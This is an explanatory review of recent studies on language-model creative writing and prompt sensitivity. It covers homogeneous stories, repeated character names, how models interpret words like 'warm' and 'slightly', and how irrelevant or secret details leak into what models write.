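*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares short stories by people and by models. It uses 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs post stories in response to prompts. The human stories are popular ones of 200 to 300 words, chosen in pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the second author had little chance to react to the first. Ten models then wrote stories from the same prompts.

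Human annotators judged 100 sets of three stories, choosing which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of the third, the reference. When the reference was by a model and the choice was between stories by a different model and a person, they chose the model's story 91.1 per cent of the time. When the reference was by a person, they still chose a model's story over another person's 72.7 per cent of the time, though only 11 sets were of this kind. An automatic method, which agreed with the annotators in 82 per cent of judgements, gave similar results on many more sets. When the reference was by a person, it chose the other person's story over a model's in 30.8 per cent of cases.

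If human stories vary widely and models write something near the middle, we should expect one person's story to be closer to a model's than to another person's. Similarly, two houses on opposite edges of a town are each closer to the market square than to each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel draw the same conclusion about the largest models, whose stories resembled individual human stories fairly well but lacked the variety found among human stories.

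The comparison isn't quite even, since a different person wrote each human story while each model wrote many. That could explain why a model's stories resemble one another, but not why they resemble other models' stories so much. The study also gives some evidence about when in training the similarity develops. Of the ten models, the one whose stories resembled one another least was a version of OLMo 3 saved after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training.

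### How much depends on the prompt

The same request can produce different replies by chance, so a better reply after a change of wording may be luck. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of chance and wording in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They used a standard creativity test, thinking of uses for a plastic bottle, rather than a story request. They gave 12 models ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 replies to each version from each model, 12,000 in all. An automatic system rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings for each reply. They also counted the ideas in each reply, a measure psychologists call fluency.

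They then divided the differences between scores among four sources. The model's share reflects how far the models' averages differ, and the prompt's share does the same for the prompts. Chance covers the differences between one model's replies to the same prompt. The interaction is what a particular pairing of model and prompt adds or takes away. Suppose a model usually scores 3.0 and a prompt usually raises scores by 0.3. We would expect the two together to score 3.3, so if they score 3.8, the interaction is 0.5.

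| Source of the differences | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt affected originality nearly as much as the model did, but it had very little effect on the number of ideas. None of the prompts specified a number, so each model followed its own default. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave more than 150 ideas on average, while Gemini 3 Pro gave about 14.

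These percentages depend on which prompts the researchers chose. The prompt's share would have been much smaller if all ten had been nearly identical. Four of the ten made only small changes to the basic prompt, such as rewording it or adding spelling mistakes, and scored about the same as it did. The gains in originality came from prompts that asked the model to think across different fields, avoid generic ideas, or act as the most creative person on the planet.

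Chance probably matters more for a single story than the 10.6 per cent figure indicates. Each originality score averaged about 48 ideas, so lucky and unlucky ones tended to cancel out, whereas a story usually has only one plot. Haase and colleagues suggest that a dissatisfied user might run the same prompt again. This is sensible advice for a poem, but a user who gets a third story about a lighthouse will probably want to change the request.

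The interaction is clear with the "most creative person" prompt, which greatly improved the scores of Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B but did little for Llama 3.3 70B. Grok ranked first with this prompt and as low as eleventh with others, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. The prompt contains no information about bottles, so it can help only if a model writes differently when given a role. Haase and colleagues think some models do this better than others, but they could not link the difference to anything in the models' training.

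Another prompt had an unintended effect. It prohibited titles and colons, and the models almost always complied. But some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, normally put a title and a colon before each idea. Without these, the ideas converged on the same phrases, and some common ones, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared word for word more than 100 times. The effect of an instruction depends partly on the default it replaces, so a rule against headings would change little for a model that never uses them.

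### Asking for something different

Thennal D K and Hatzel had several models take turns writing stories from the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories, including the other models', and was told to make its own as different as possible. This made each model's stories somewhat less alike, but they were still much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped only the version of OLMo that had not yet gone through preference training.

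Changing the wording looked more promising in tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, who tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" on 12 topics and 15 models. All five made the replies more varied as measured by embeddings, and telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best. But the replies did not clearly contain more ideas. A measure of how many different ideas were in regular use rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. The most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the replies that could be classified, but this result is hard to trust because the share that could not be classified roughly doubled. The researchers also did not check whether the metaphors were any good.

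Verbalized sampling makes a bigger change to the prompt, asking for several replies with their probabilities. A typical version tells the model to do the following:

1. Write five possible responses to the request, each marked off from the others.
2. Give each response a probability.
3. Draw the responses at random from the full range of possibilities, or only from unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

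The user, or a program, then picks one of the five. Someone writing a poem for their father's funeral could ask for five opening lines this way and continue with the one that suits him best.

Zhang and colleagues explain why this should work. When a model is asked to "Tell me a joke about coffee", its most likely reply is the most typical coffee joke, but when it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, its most likely reply is a typical list, which contains different jokes. Training may have narrowed the range of lists too, but the most likely list still has more variety than the most likely joke.

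The researchers tested the idea by asking for the name of a US state. Direct requests kept producing the same few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of web text. These may not match how often the model would give each answer, since, as we saw earlier, tuned models can describe a spread of answers that they fail to produce when asked for one at a time.

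For poems, stories and jokes, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests, as measured by embeddings. It recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before post-training, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Quality suffered when the researchers asked for too many responses at once, so they asked for a few at a time. These results are compatible with the disappointing ones with human stories, because twice as much variety as a very repetitive model may still be less than a group of people would produce.

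A model writing a list can avoid repeating items already on it, and studies disagree on whether also asking for probabilities adds variety. Zhang and colleagues found that it does, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports little or no advantage over asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, up to 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 89.8 per cent of the possibilities with a plain request and 84.3 per cent with probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6 and 89.8 per cent. These questions did not ask for stories, so it remains unclear whether the result holds for creative writing. But a user who would rather leave out the probabilities may lose little by just asking for five different versions.

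### Banning names and tracking them

Character names make repetition easy to count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examined 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. The prompts gave five pictograms, or words for them, that each story had to include in order. The study's measure of repetition is the probability that two characters picked at random from a set of stories have the same name:

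SR = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of named characters, and c_i is the number with name i. The result, which the researchers call the Slop Ratio, is a collision rate.

Suppose four of ten characters are called Elias, three Elara, and one each Ruth, Tom and Amir. The top of the formula is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 18, because names that occur once add nothing. The bottom is 10 × 9 = 90, so the collision rate is 20 per cent. Now suppose we ban Elias and Elara, and the next ten characters include four called Hemlock and six with unique names. The top is now 4 × 3 = 12 and the rate is 13 per cent. A check for the banned names would find none of them and miss the repetition of Hemlock.

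To detect this, the researchers divided the collision rate into two parts. One counts collisions involving common names, defined as those given to at least 2 per cent of a model's characters under the ordinary prompt, and the other counts collisions involving all other names. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most-used names, collisions involving common names fell from 7.0 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but collisions involving other names rose from 0.2 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

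Banning a model's most common choices shifts the repetition to another choice, because the ban doesn't make the remaining ones more even. For example, a model might pick Elias 60 per cent of the time, Elara 25, Hemlock 10 and other names 5. If Elias and Elara are banned, Hemlock has 10 of the remaining 15 points, so it appears two thirds of the time.

The study calls this a balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another swell. The comparison doesn't quite fit bans, which reduced the total from 7.3 per cent to about 1.6. Their worse side effect was to make names less natural. In English, the share of characters with a first name found in US records fell from 52 to 20 per cent. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, also got worse. It had rarely named its characters, but with a list of forbidden names it produced 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine in about 200 stories.

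Merely telling models to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect, and repetition rose in 13 of the 20. What worked best was a method that chooses the names separately from the story:

1. The model writes the story with blanks in place of names.
2. In a second request, it proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability, as in verbalized sampling.
3. A program looks up how common each name was in the model's ordinary stories and how common it has become in the current batch, and takes the higher figure.
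4. The program rejects any set containing a name at or above 2 per cent and picks the most probable set that remains. If none remains, it takes the set with the lowest total.
5. It fills in the blanks and updates its counts.

If Hemlock begins to replace Elias and reaches 2 per cent of the characters in the batch, the program starts rejecting it too, which a fixed list cannot do. With this method, the average collision rate fell from 7.3 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

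Tracking accounted for only part of the reduction. Choosing names in a separate step cut the rate by 4.3 percentage points, and asking for five sets of names with probabilities brought the reduction to 6.2 points. Strict tracking added only another half point. It mattered more for the most repetitive models, because without it a model could keep using an old favourite. In one run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara remained the top name throughout.

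The 0.4 per cent figure also treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. For first names alone, the rate was 1.0 per cent. This was still far below the ordinary level, but hardly better than the 1.1 per cent from having a second model review each story and ask for changes. The tracking method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

Readers did not clearly notice an improvement. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. By majority vote, they found the tracked names more natural than the ordinary ones in six of the eight comparisons that produced a winner, but judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. Both results could be due to chance. A benefit visible only across hundreds of stories would understandably be hard to see in a pair. A parent who wants one bedtime story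 has no batch to track and can choose the name themselves.

### What models share and where they differ

The names also show how much models differ. The table gives the most common name in about 200 stories from each of six models, before and after the ban on that model's 20 favourites.

| Model | Favourite name | Collision rate | Favourite after the ban | Collision rate after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
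| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | 18.8% | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | 15.1% | Zog (30) | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | 9.1% | Hemlock (44) | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira (19) | 3.8% | Rowan (6) | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Leo (23) | 3.2% | Zephyr (21) | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | 3.2% | Veyra (42) | 1.7% |

Gemma's reuse of the name Tiber was specific to that model and mostly to English, so a list of names to avoid made for one model or language may be of little use for another. Models also differ in how often they reuse names. Two characters from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stories were about six times as likely to share a name as two from DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

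Other favourites, Elara, Elias and Leo, were among the five most common names in all four languages when the researchers combined the models' results. Their popularity with parents does not explain this. In English, none of the models' top five names was among the top five in the US birth records used for comparison (Jacob, Michael, Ethan, Emma and Isabella). Leo topped both lists in French, but 16.6 per cent of the models' French characters had the name, compared with 0.7 per cent of newborns.

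The lighthouse stories suggest that models share more than names. Each of the four models had its own preferences, but nearly all of them used nearly all of 61 common names, places and occupations, and the occupations tended to belong to a quiet, pre-modern village. Switching from one chatbot to another therefore changes the hero much more reliably than it changes the kind of story. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble one another because their developers use overlapping data or train on text that other models have written, but they could not check this without access to the data.

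## Experiments on vague and subjective words

Researchers test how a word affects a model's replies by comparing its replies to a prompt with and without that word. The difference is the word's operational meaning, which may differ from its dictionary definition. For example, if adding "warm" to a prompt made a model add first names to its eulogies and changed nothing else, then adding first names would be the operational meaning of "warm" for that model.

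### A thesaurus of effects

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for words whose operational meaning would surprise the people using them. They drew up 210 phrases for editing text and 132 for requesting it, including "warm", "brief" and "sentimental". This gave 27,084 pairs in which asking for one quality might also produce another, far too many to check by generating and reading texts. They therefore built a tool that predicts which pairs are worth testing:

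1. The model answers 100 ethical questions, then edits its answers to fit each phrase, for example to make them wittier.
2. For each phrase, a program works out what change inside the model would have the same effect as adding the phrase to the prompt. The result is a list of numbers that describes the phrase's effect.
3. The program compares these lists. Phrases with very similar lists count as synonyms for that model, and phrases with very different lists count as unlike. This is the model's thesaurus.
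4. People say whether they would expect text edited to have one quality to gain the other as well. Their answers form a second thesaurus.
5. The program picks out the pairs on which the two disagree.
6. The model writes new texts with and without the phrase, and a judge checks whether the predicted effect occurs.

The second step uses this formula:

e(w) = average of ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here x is a plain prompt, such as "write an article about cats", and o_w is the text the model wrote when the prompt also contained the phrase w, such as "enthusiastic". The model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to those numbers would most quickly increase the probability of the enthusiastic article given the plain prompt. The researchers changed only the numbers for the first token and averaged the result over 100 prompts. They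 compared phrases by cosine similarity, the measure used earlier for whole replies. For Llama 3 8B, two phrases had to score at least 0.98 to count as synonyms.

For the human thesaurus, ten people recruited online labelled 1,260 pairs that the model's thesaurus had marked as very similar or very different. Three of them labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only unanimous answers. They also made a cheaper version in which GPT-4 predicted what people would expect.

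In a disagreement, a word either has an unexpected side effect or lacks an effect that people expect. The researchers tested both kinds on two tasks, editing answers to ethical questions and writing pieces such as blog posts, letters and essays. GPT-4 compared the texts written with and without the word, shown in random order, and judged which had more of the relevant quality. The table gives some of the predicted side effects, each tested on 100 prompts.

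| Model and task | Word in the prompt | Predicted side effect | Text with the word had more | Text without it had more | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, writing | enthusiastic | dishonest | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, writing | humorous | inaccurate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, writing | brief | terse | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, writing | sentimental | provocative | 97 | 3 | 0 |
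| Mistral 7B, editing | witty | harassing | 78 | 1 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B, writing | witty | disrespectful | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B, writing | sentimental | existential | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, writing | warm | forceful | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The prediction about "warm" was wrong, since the warm texts were usually less forceful than the plain ones. But most predictions did better than chance. When Llama 3 8B wrote the texts and people had supplied the expectations, the predicted side effects appeared in 79.7 per cent of comparisons on average, compared with 48.1 per cent for pairs chosen from the human judgements alone, without the model's thesaurus. The method was much worse at finding missing effects, which appeared in about 30 per cent of comparisons or fewer on the same task.

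The 97 per cent figure for Llama means that GPT-4 nearly always judged the enthusiastic article more dishonest than the plain one, though the difference could be small. It is not the share of enthusiastic articles that contained lies. In one example, the enthusiastic article about a space telescope presented water vapour on Mars as a major breakthrough and a possible sign of life. Readers would disagree about whether that is dishonesty or hype. GPT-4 sometimes used the label "harmful" even more loosely. It applied the label to a quirky article about household gadgets whose printed extract is only a joke about a toaster watching its owner.

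GPT-4 differed from people in more than harshness. Jones and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 comparisons, covering two pairs of qualities. The people's judgments showed the predicted effect in 97 per cent of the comparisons, and GPT-4's in only 86 per cent.

The wording of the prompts also exaggerated the effects. The model was told to make each text "maximally" enthusiastic, witty or warm, which few users would request. A eulogy made as witty as possible is likely to insult somebody, unlike one with a single dry joke. Some of the results classed as unexpected were also fairly predictable. GPT-4, used as a stand-in for human opinion, classed terseness as an unexpected result of asking for brevity, but many people would expect it. The human labellers were instructed to count any change that made a text worse as unexpected, so offensive humour would count even if it was predictable.

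Both models were small and are now old, so the rates may not apply to current chatbots. The more general finding is that a word can bring in qualities the user didn't ask for, and that these qualities differ between models. The researchers suggest developers use the tool to find safer substitutes, such as "energetic" for "enthusiastic".

### Words that work for no obvious reason

A larger model can also respond to a word in a way the user would not predict. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They trained only the numbers representing that word, using examples that paired it with one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

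Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. The word looked like a mistake, but when they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its lack answer about tiramisu was a recipe of barely ten words. The same instruction cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the invented word, from 37 sentences to 4.

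That name may go too far, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. The experiment was informal, and "lack" was an unusually successful synonym. Across seven invented words, the model's first synonym produced on average only 25 per cent of the change that researchers had trained the model to make in response to the invented word. Longer descriptions in the model's own words produced 83 per cent. A model can therefore often describe how a word changes its replies, but its one-word synonyms are much less reliable.

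Even a precise instruction can affect some models more than others. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), identical instructions to answer briefly cut the length of replies by 60 per cent in large models but only 15 per cent in small ones. For multiple-choice questions, the instruction was to give just the letter and a one-sentence explanation, which leaves little room for interpretation. The differences could be larger for a phrase such as "keep it short", which doesn't specify a length.

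### Ten ways to say how much

Words such as "slightly" and "considerably" tell a model how far to go, and researchers can measure their effect when the reply is a number. For Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, the task was to divide an imaginary job's time among three activities. The prompt was "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation", and Claude Haiku 4.5 replied by setting a percentage for innovation. Tabach used ten words, listed here from weakest to strongest according to the study's own ranking:

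- slightly, marginally
- somewhat, mildly
- moderately
- considerably, substantially
- significantly
- drastically, dramatically

Each prompt ran 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7. A second set of prompts and a few controls brought the total to 6,620 runs.

At a temperature of 0, the ten words produced only five different median percentages. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 per cent in every run. "Moderately" gave 45 per cent, perhaps because the model interpreted it as an instruction to be moderate. The stronger words gave between 60 and 70 per cent. The model distinguished weak words from strong ones, but choosing "mildly" over "slightly" made no difference. At the higher temperature the answers varied more, but the ten words still produced only six different medians.

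The four weak words may not have caused the 50 per cent. Tabach did not test the prompt without any of them, so the model might choose 50 per cent whenever someone asks for more innovation.

The second set of prompts also included the current percentage, which ranged from 0 to 89. This greatly changed the effect of the words.

| Current share of time | What the ten words did |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5% | Strong words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak words |
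| 50% | The difference was 5 points |
| 75% | All ten words gave a median of 80% |
| 89% | The five weakest words always produced a small increase, and four of the five strongest almost always produced no change |

The exception at 89 per cent was "drastically", which usually led the model to raise the share to about 91 per cent. It seems to have taken the word to mean "as much as possible". With "dramatically", it refused in 29 of 30 runs, usually saying that the shares must add up to 100.

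Tabach reports that the starting share explained about ten times as much of the variation in the results as the word did. This is partly because the experiment measured the final share, not the size of the increase. Adding five points to every starting share would still give a higher final share from 75 per cent than from 10. The ratio also averages two opposite patterns. The word mattered when there was plenty of room to increase the share, but hardly at all when there was little. When the starting share was 25 per cent or lower, the word explained 65.3 per cent of the variation and the starting share 12.5 per cent. Between 32 and 75 per cent, the word explained only 6.5 per cent and the starting share 88 per cent.

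People also adjust such words to the situation, so a "slight" increase means something different for a child's bedtime than for a country's taxes. Tabach cites a 1959 study by Norman Cliff in which adverbs like "slightly" worked as fairly stable multipliers of the adjectives they modified, but its participants only judged words and didn't act on them. Nobody has given Tabach's ten words to people with the same task, so the ranking itself is untested, and people might treat the four weakest words as equivalent too. Tabach's study also covers only one small model, one kind of task and requests for an increase.

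### Why not state everything?

Because a model may misread a vague word, a user might replace it with exact requirements and add everything else that matters. Yang and colleagues found good reasons both for and against doing this. The models they tested reliably met 41.1 per cent of the requirements that a prompt left out, but these successes were fragile.

To study the effect of updates, the researchers compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. For 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, replies met the requirement over 20 per cent less often after an update, almost twice the share for stated requirements. Rewriting the rest of the prompt also changed how often replies met a requirement, sometimes for the better, and this rate varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A person who always gets a sensible structure without asking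 for it may therefore lose it when the company changes the model or when an unrelated sentence in the prompt changes.

Models are more likely to meet a requirement when the prompt states it. When the prompt contained only one requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. But when it contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent of them on average, and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7 per cent. A typical GPT-4o reply would therefore miss about three.

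Some of these requirements were hard to combine. For example, a product description that is easy to skim usually needs headings or bullet points, which another requirement might forbid. Other requirements were missed even without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success in using analogies and examples to explain computer code fell by 81.3 per cent with the longer prompts. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once. Both models are now well behind the best available, so that ability has probably improved, but the conflicts would remain for any model.

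A shorter list of requirements can work better. The researchers wrote a program that tried different combinations of the 19 requirements on Llama 3.3 70B and kept the one whose replies met the most requirements, including those left out of the prompt. The chosen prompts improved results by 3.8 per cent on average and were more than 40 per cent shorter. The program removed 77 per cent of the format requirements, compared with 52.8 per cent of requirements overall, probably because models often get the format right without being told.

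Someone writing a single eulogy can't run such a test, but they can apply the same idea by asking for a first draft, seeing what the model got right without being told, and then giving instructions only about what it got wrong.

### Removing details one at a time

Yang and colleagues changed how many requirements a prompt contained. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, instead made a single instruction steadily less informative. They used recorded sessions of a puzzle in which a person sees the target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 pieces to place. The AI sees the pieces but not the pattern. The researchers replaced the person's instruction with one of four versions and gave each, along with the earlier conversation, to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5:

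1. The piece's number, colour, pattern and position
2. Its colour, pattern and position
3. Its colour only: "Place the pink piece."
4. No description: "Place the next piece."

The researchers call the last version vague, but in this report's terms these instructions are underspecified. The original human instruction was a fifth level, between the second and third. The table shows the average change for each step towards less information when the models saw the puzzle as images.

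| Model | Change in accuracy per step | Change in how often it placed a piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −21.2 points | −9.3 points |
| GPT-5 | −20.2 points | −24.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.5 points | −23.2 points |

All three models became less accurate as the instructions lost detail. GPT-4.1 usually placed a piece anyway, while the two newer models increasingly placed nothing. Models that placed nothing did not necessarily ask for clarification. With the original instructions, even GPT-5, which asked most often, did so in only 16.7 per cent of turns.

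Whether the models held back from placing a piece also depended on what made the task harder. In another test, Poelitz and colleagues kept the instruction the same but added five pieces that closely resembled the right one, so the description no longer identified a single piece. Accuracy again fell sharply, but the models placed a piece about as often as before. When asked separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, they did not usually spread their estimates over the similar pieces. In more than a third of cases, the piece they rated most likely changed, often to one of the lookalikes, and they rated the new piece nearly as likely as they had rated the old one.

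The newer models therefore seemed to detect when an instruction contained very little information, but not when a normal-looking instruction fitted several things. The second problem could easily arise in personal writing. A daughter might paste in two pages of family notes and ask for "the story about his brother", forgetting that her father had two brothers, and a model might choose one without pointing out the ambiguity. This is only an analogy, as nobody has shown that models treat family stories as they treat puzzle pieces. Holding back would not always help, because most requests for a eulogy are incomplete and the model would rarely write one.

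### A warmer and slightly shorter eulogy

None of these experiments used a funeral speech, so we can only infer how their results apply to two common requests, "make it warmer" and "a bit shorter".

"Warmer" doesn't specify how much warmer a reply should be or what should change, so researchers who want warmth from a model have to define it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used four levels of warmth, from prompts that avoid emotional language to prompts that put emotional connection ahead of nearly everything else. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite replies as if they came from the user's closest and most supportive friend. The warm versions acknowledged the user's feelings and used words such as "we" and "together".

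That kind of warmth suits a chatbot consoling a grieving son better than it suits his eulogy, where he is speaking to relatives about someone else. If a model has learned that warmth means comforting the person it is talking to, it could respond to "make it warmer" by adding lines about how hard loss is and how nobody has to face it alone, when the son may have wanted more about his father.

The one side effect listed above for "warm" mostly failed to appear in the thesaurus study, so there is little reason to worry about the word itself. Near-synonyms may be riskier. Both small models produced more provocative text when told to be sentimental, and a user might easily ask for "more sentimental" when "warmer" has not worked. The result for "enthusiastic" suggests also checking for exaggeration and invented memories, which a model may have used to make a speech more affectionate. Comparing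 the facts in the old and new drafts would catch these, and takes only a minute or two for a short speech.

"A bit shorter" doesn't specify how much to cut or what to cut. If the results for architects' time carry over, replacing "a bit" with "slightly" or "somewhat" may make no difference, and the size of the cut may depend more on the draft's current length. But Tabach did not test requests for less of something, and models might treat those differently. "Brief" could also change the tone, since both small models made their texts terser when asked for brevity, and a terse eulogy can sound cold. A son who asks for a warmer and briefer speech may therefore be making conflicting requests.

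Giving a number avoids some of this. In Tabach's control runs, the model reproduced exact percentages every time. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) automatically tested many prompt wordings to derive rules for controlling length. It recommends giving a word count, a range or a maximum, and combining phrases such as "short and to the point" with a clear target. The son might ask for 500 words instead of 650, and say that the story about the night bus has to stay.

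## Experiments on tone and stray details

Besides instructions such as "warm" and "slightly", a prompt contains things the user doesn't mean as instructions, such as a passing remark or an irritable tone. To test whether these change the reply, researchers vary only them and keep the task the same.

### Yellow and the school bus

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "semantic leakage" for the influence of an irrelevant detail in the prompt on the content of the output. Given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". When the prompt described a man who liked koalas, the output gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. Sometimes the model drew on an unintended meaning of a phrase. When the prompt described a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking and hurt herself the next day,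 the model wrote that she had injured her ankle.

They wrote 109 prompts containing such a detail, each with a control prompt that left it out, and scored the results as follows:

1. The model completes both prompts.
2. A program uses embeddings to compare each completion with the detail, for example "yellow".
3. The pair scores 1 if the completion written with the detail is closer to it, 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 for a tie.
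4. The average over all pairs is the leak rate.

A model that ignored the details would score about 50 per cent. All 13 models, from the GPT and Llama families, scored higher, from 61 to 86 per cent depending on the model and on which of three similarity measures the researchers used. GPT-4o scored 70, 77 and 85 per cent on the three measures. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also compared completions from the largest Llama 3 model. Their judgements gave it a score of 66.7 per cent, compared with 71 to 77 per cent on the automatic measures.

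A leak rate of 75 per cent can mean that only half of the replies contain a leak, because half of the remaining replies would be counted as leaks by chance. The researchers also picked details with strong associations, so the rates don't show how often leakage happens in ordinary use.

Post-trained Llama models generally leaked more than the versions without post-training. Gonen and colleagues suspect that training rewards completions built around the detail because they seem less generic, but they did not test this.

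Leakage also appeared in longer texts. GPT-4o set its story about a child named Coral in a seaside town, where she collects shells and meets dolphins. The leak rate across 23 such names was between 61 and 79 per cent. A user who wanted to cook with a blue pan got a recipe for blueberry pancakes, and one with a white pan got chicken Alfredo.

Not all of this may be a mistake. Under Grice's maxim of relation, readers assume that a remark is there for a reason, so a person asked to finish the sentence about the man who likes yellow might also choose a job associated with yellow. The study did not give people the same prompts. Some users may also welcome these associations, such as a parent who names a heroine Coral and gets a story with dolphins.

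*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested one benign explanation for why an irrelevant detail leaks into a model's answer, which is that the model builds a consistent picture of a single person. In this test, the detail described someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the prompt was about one man. In a second experiment, the prompt placed an unnamed person near something with a gender stereotype, such as a flower shop, and asked for the person's likely gender. When the person only walked past a place or thing associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, the shift from walking past was 73 per cent as large as the shift when the person shopped there or took part.

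This is good evidence against the single-person explanation. It is weaker evidence against the conversational one, because someone reading a prompt of two short sentences still has little reason to think the first is irrelevant. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts short because a long text contains many influences at once, and eight of their nine models were small. It is therefore unclear how much one stray detail matters in a page of family notes.

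### A secret word in a story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether models can ignore a detail when told to. They gave models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention it, refer to it or hint at it in any way, and had them write a short story on any subject. A language model, usually the one that had written the stories, then read two stories written with different secrets and had to say which one went with a given word. Guessing would succeed half the time.

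None of the stories contained its secret word, but many gave it away through their subject or setting. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an instrument with strings and a bow. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a separate test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word.

| Model | Right story chosen, secret in the system prompt | Right story chosen, secret in the user's message | Right story chosen after an order to avoid all associations | Exact word named |
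|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 88.6% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 79.5% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 93.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 86.9% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 55.5% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

The study's best-known figure, 79 per cent, is the reader's accuracy, 29 points above chance. The secret was easier to detect when it was in the user's message, where an ordinary user would put it. Opus identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories even more accurately than DeepSeek did, so the clues are in the text and not just specific to one model. Holtzman and West say they can informally spot the secrets themselves, but they did not test human readers.

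The effect depends on the word. With 15 nouns such as "panel" and "cheek", drawn at random from a frequency list, the scores of the first four models in the table fell to between 60 and 70 per cent. The 420 trials per model are also weaker evidence than 420 independent trials would be, because they reuse stories about the same 15 words. This makes GPT-5.4's score of 41.9 per cent hard to interpret. Holtzman and West regard it as leakage in reverse, but GPT-5.4 was right every time about "entropy" and never about "bracket", so a few unusual stories could have produced the average.

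Short jokes showed no leakage, with accuracy between 46 and 55 per cent. Opus told the same joke, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything, for 11 of the 15 secrets, and such a strong default left no room for the secret to influence the joke. Jokes with three or four paragraphs of build-up did leak, at about 70 per cent for Sonnet and DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, yet only Llama's clearly leaked. Leakage seems to depend more on how many choices are left open to the model than on how much it writes.

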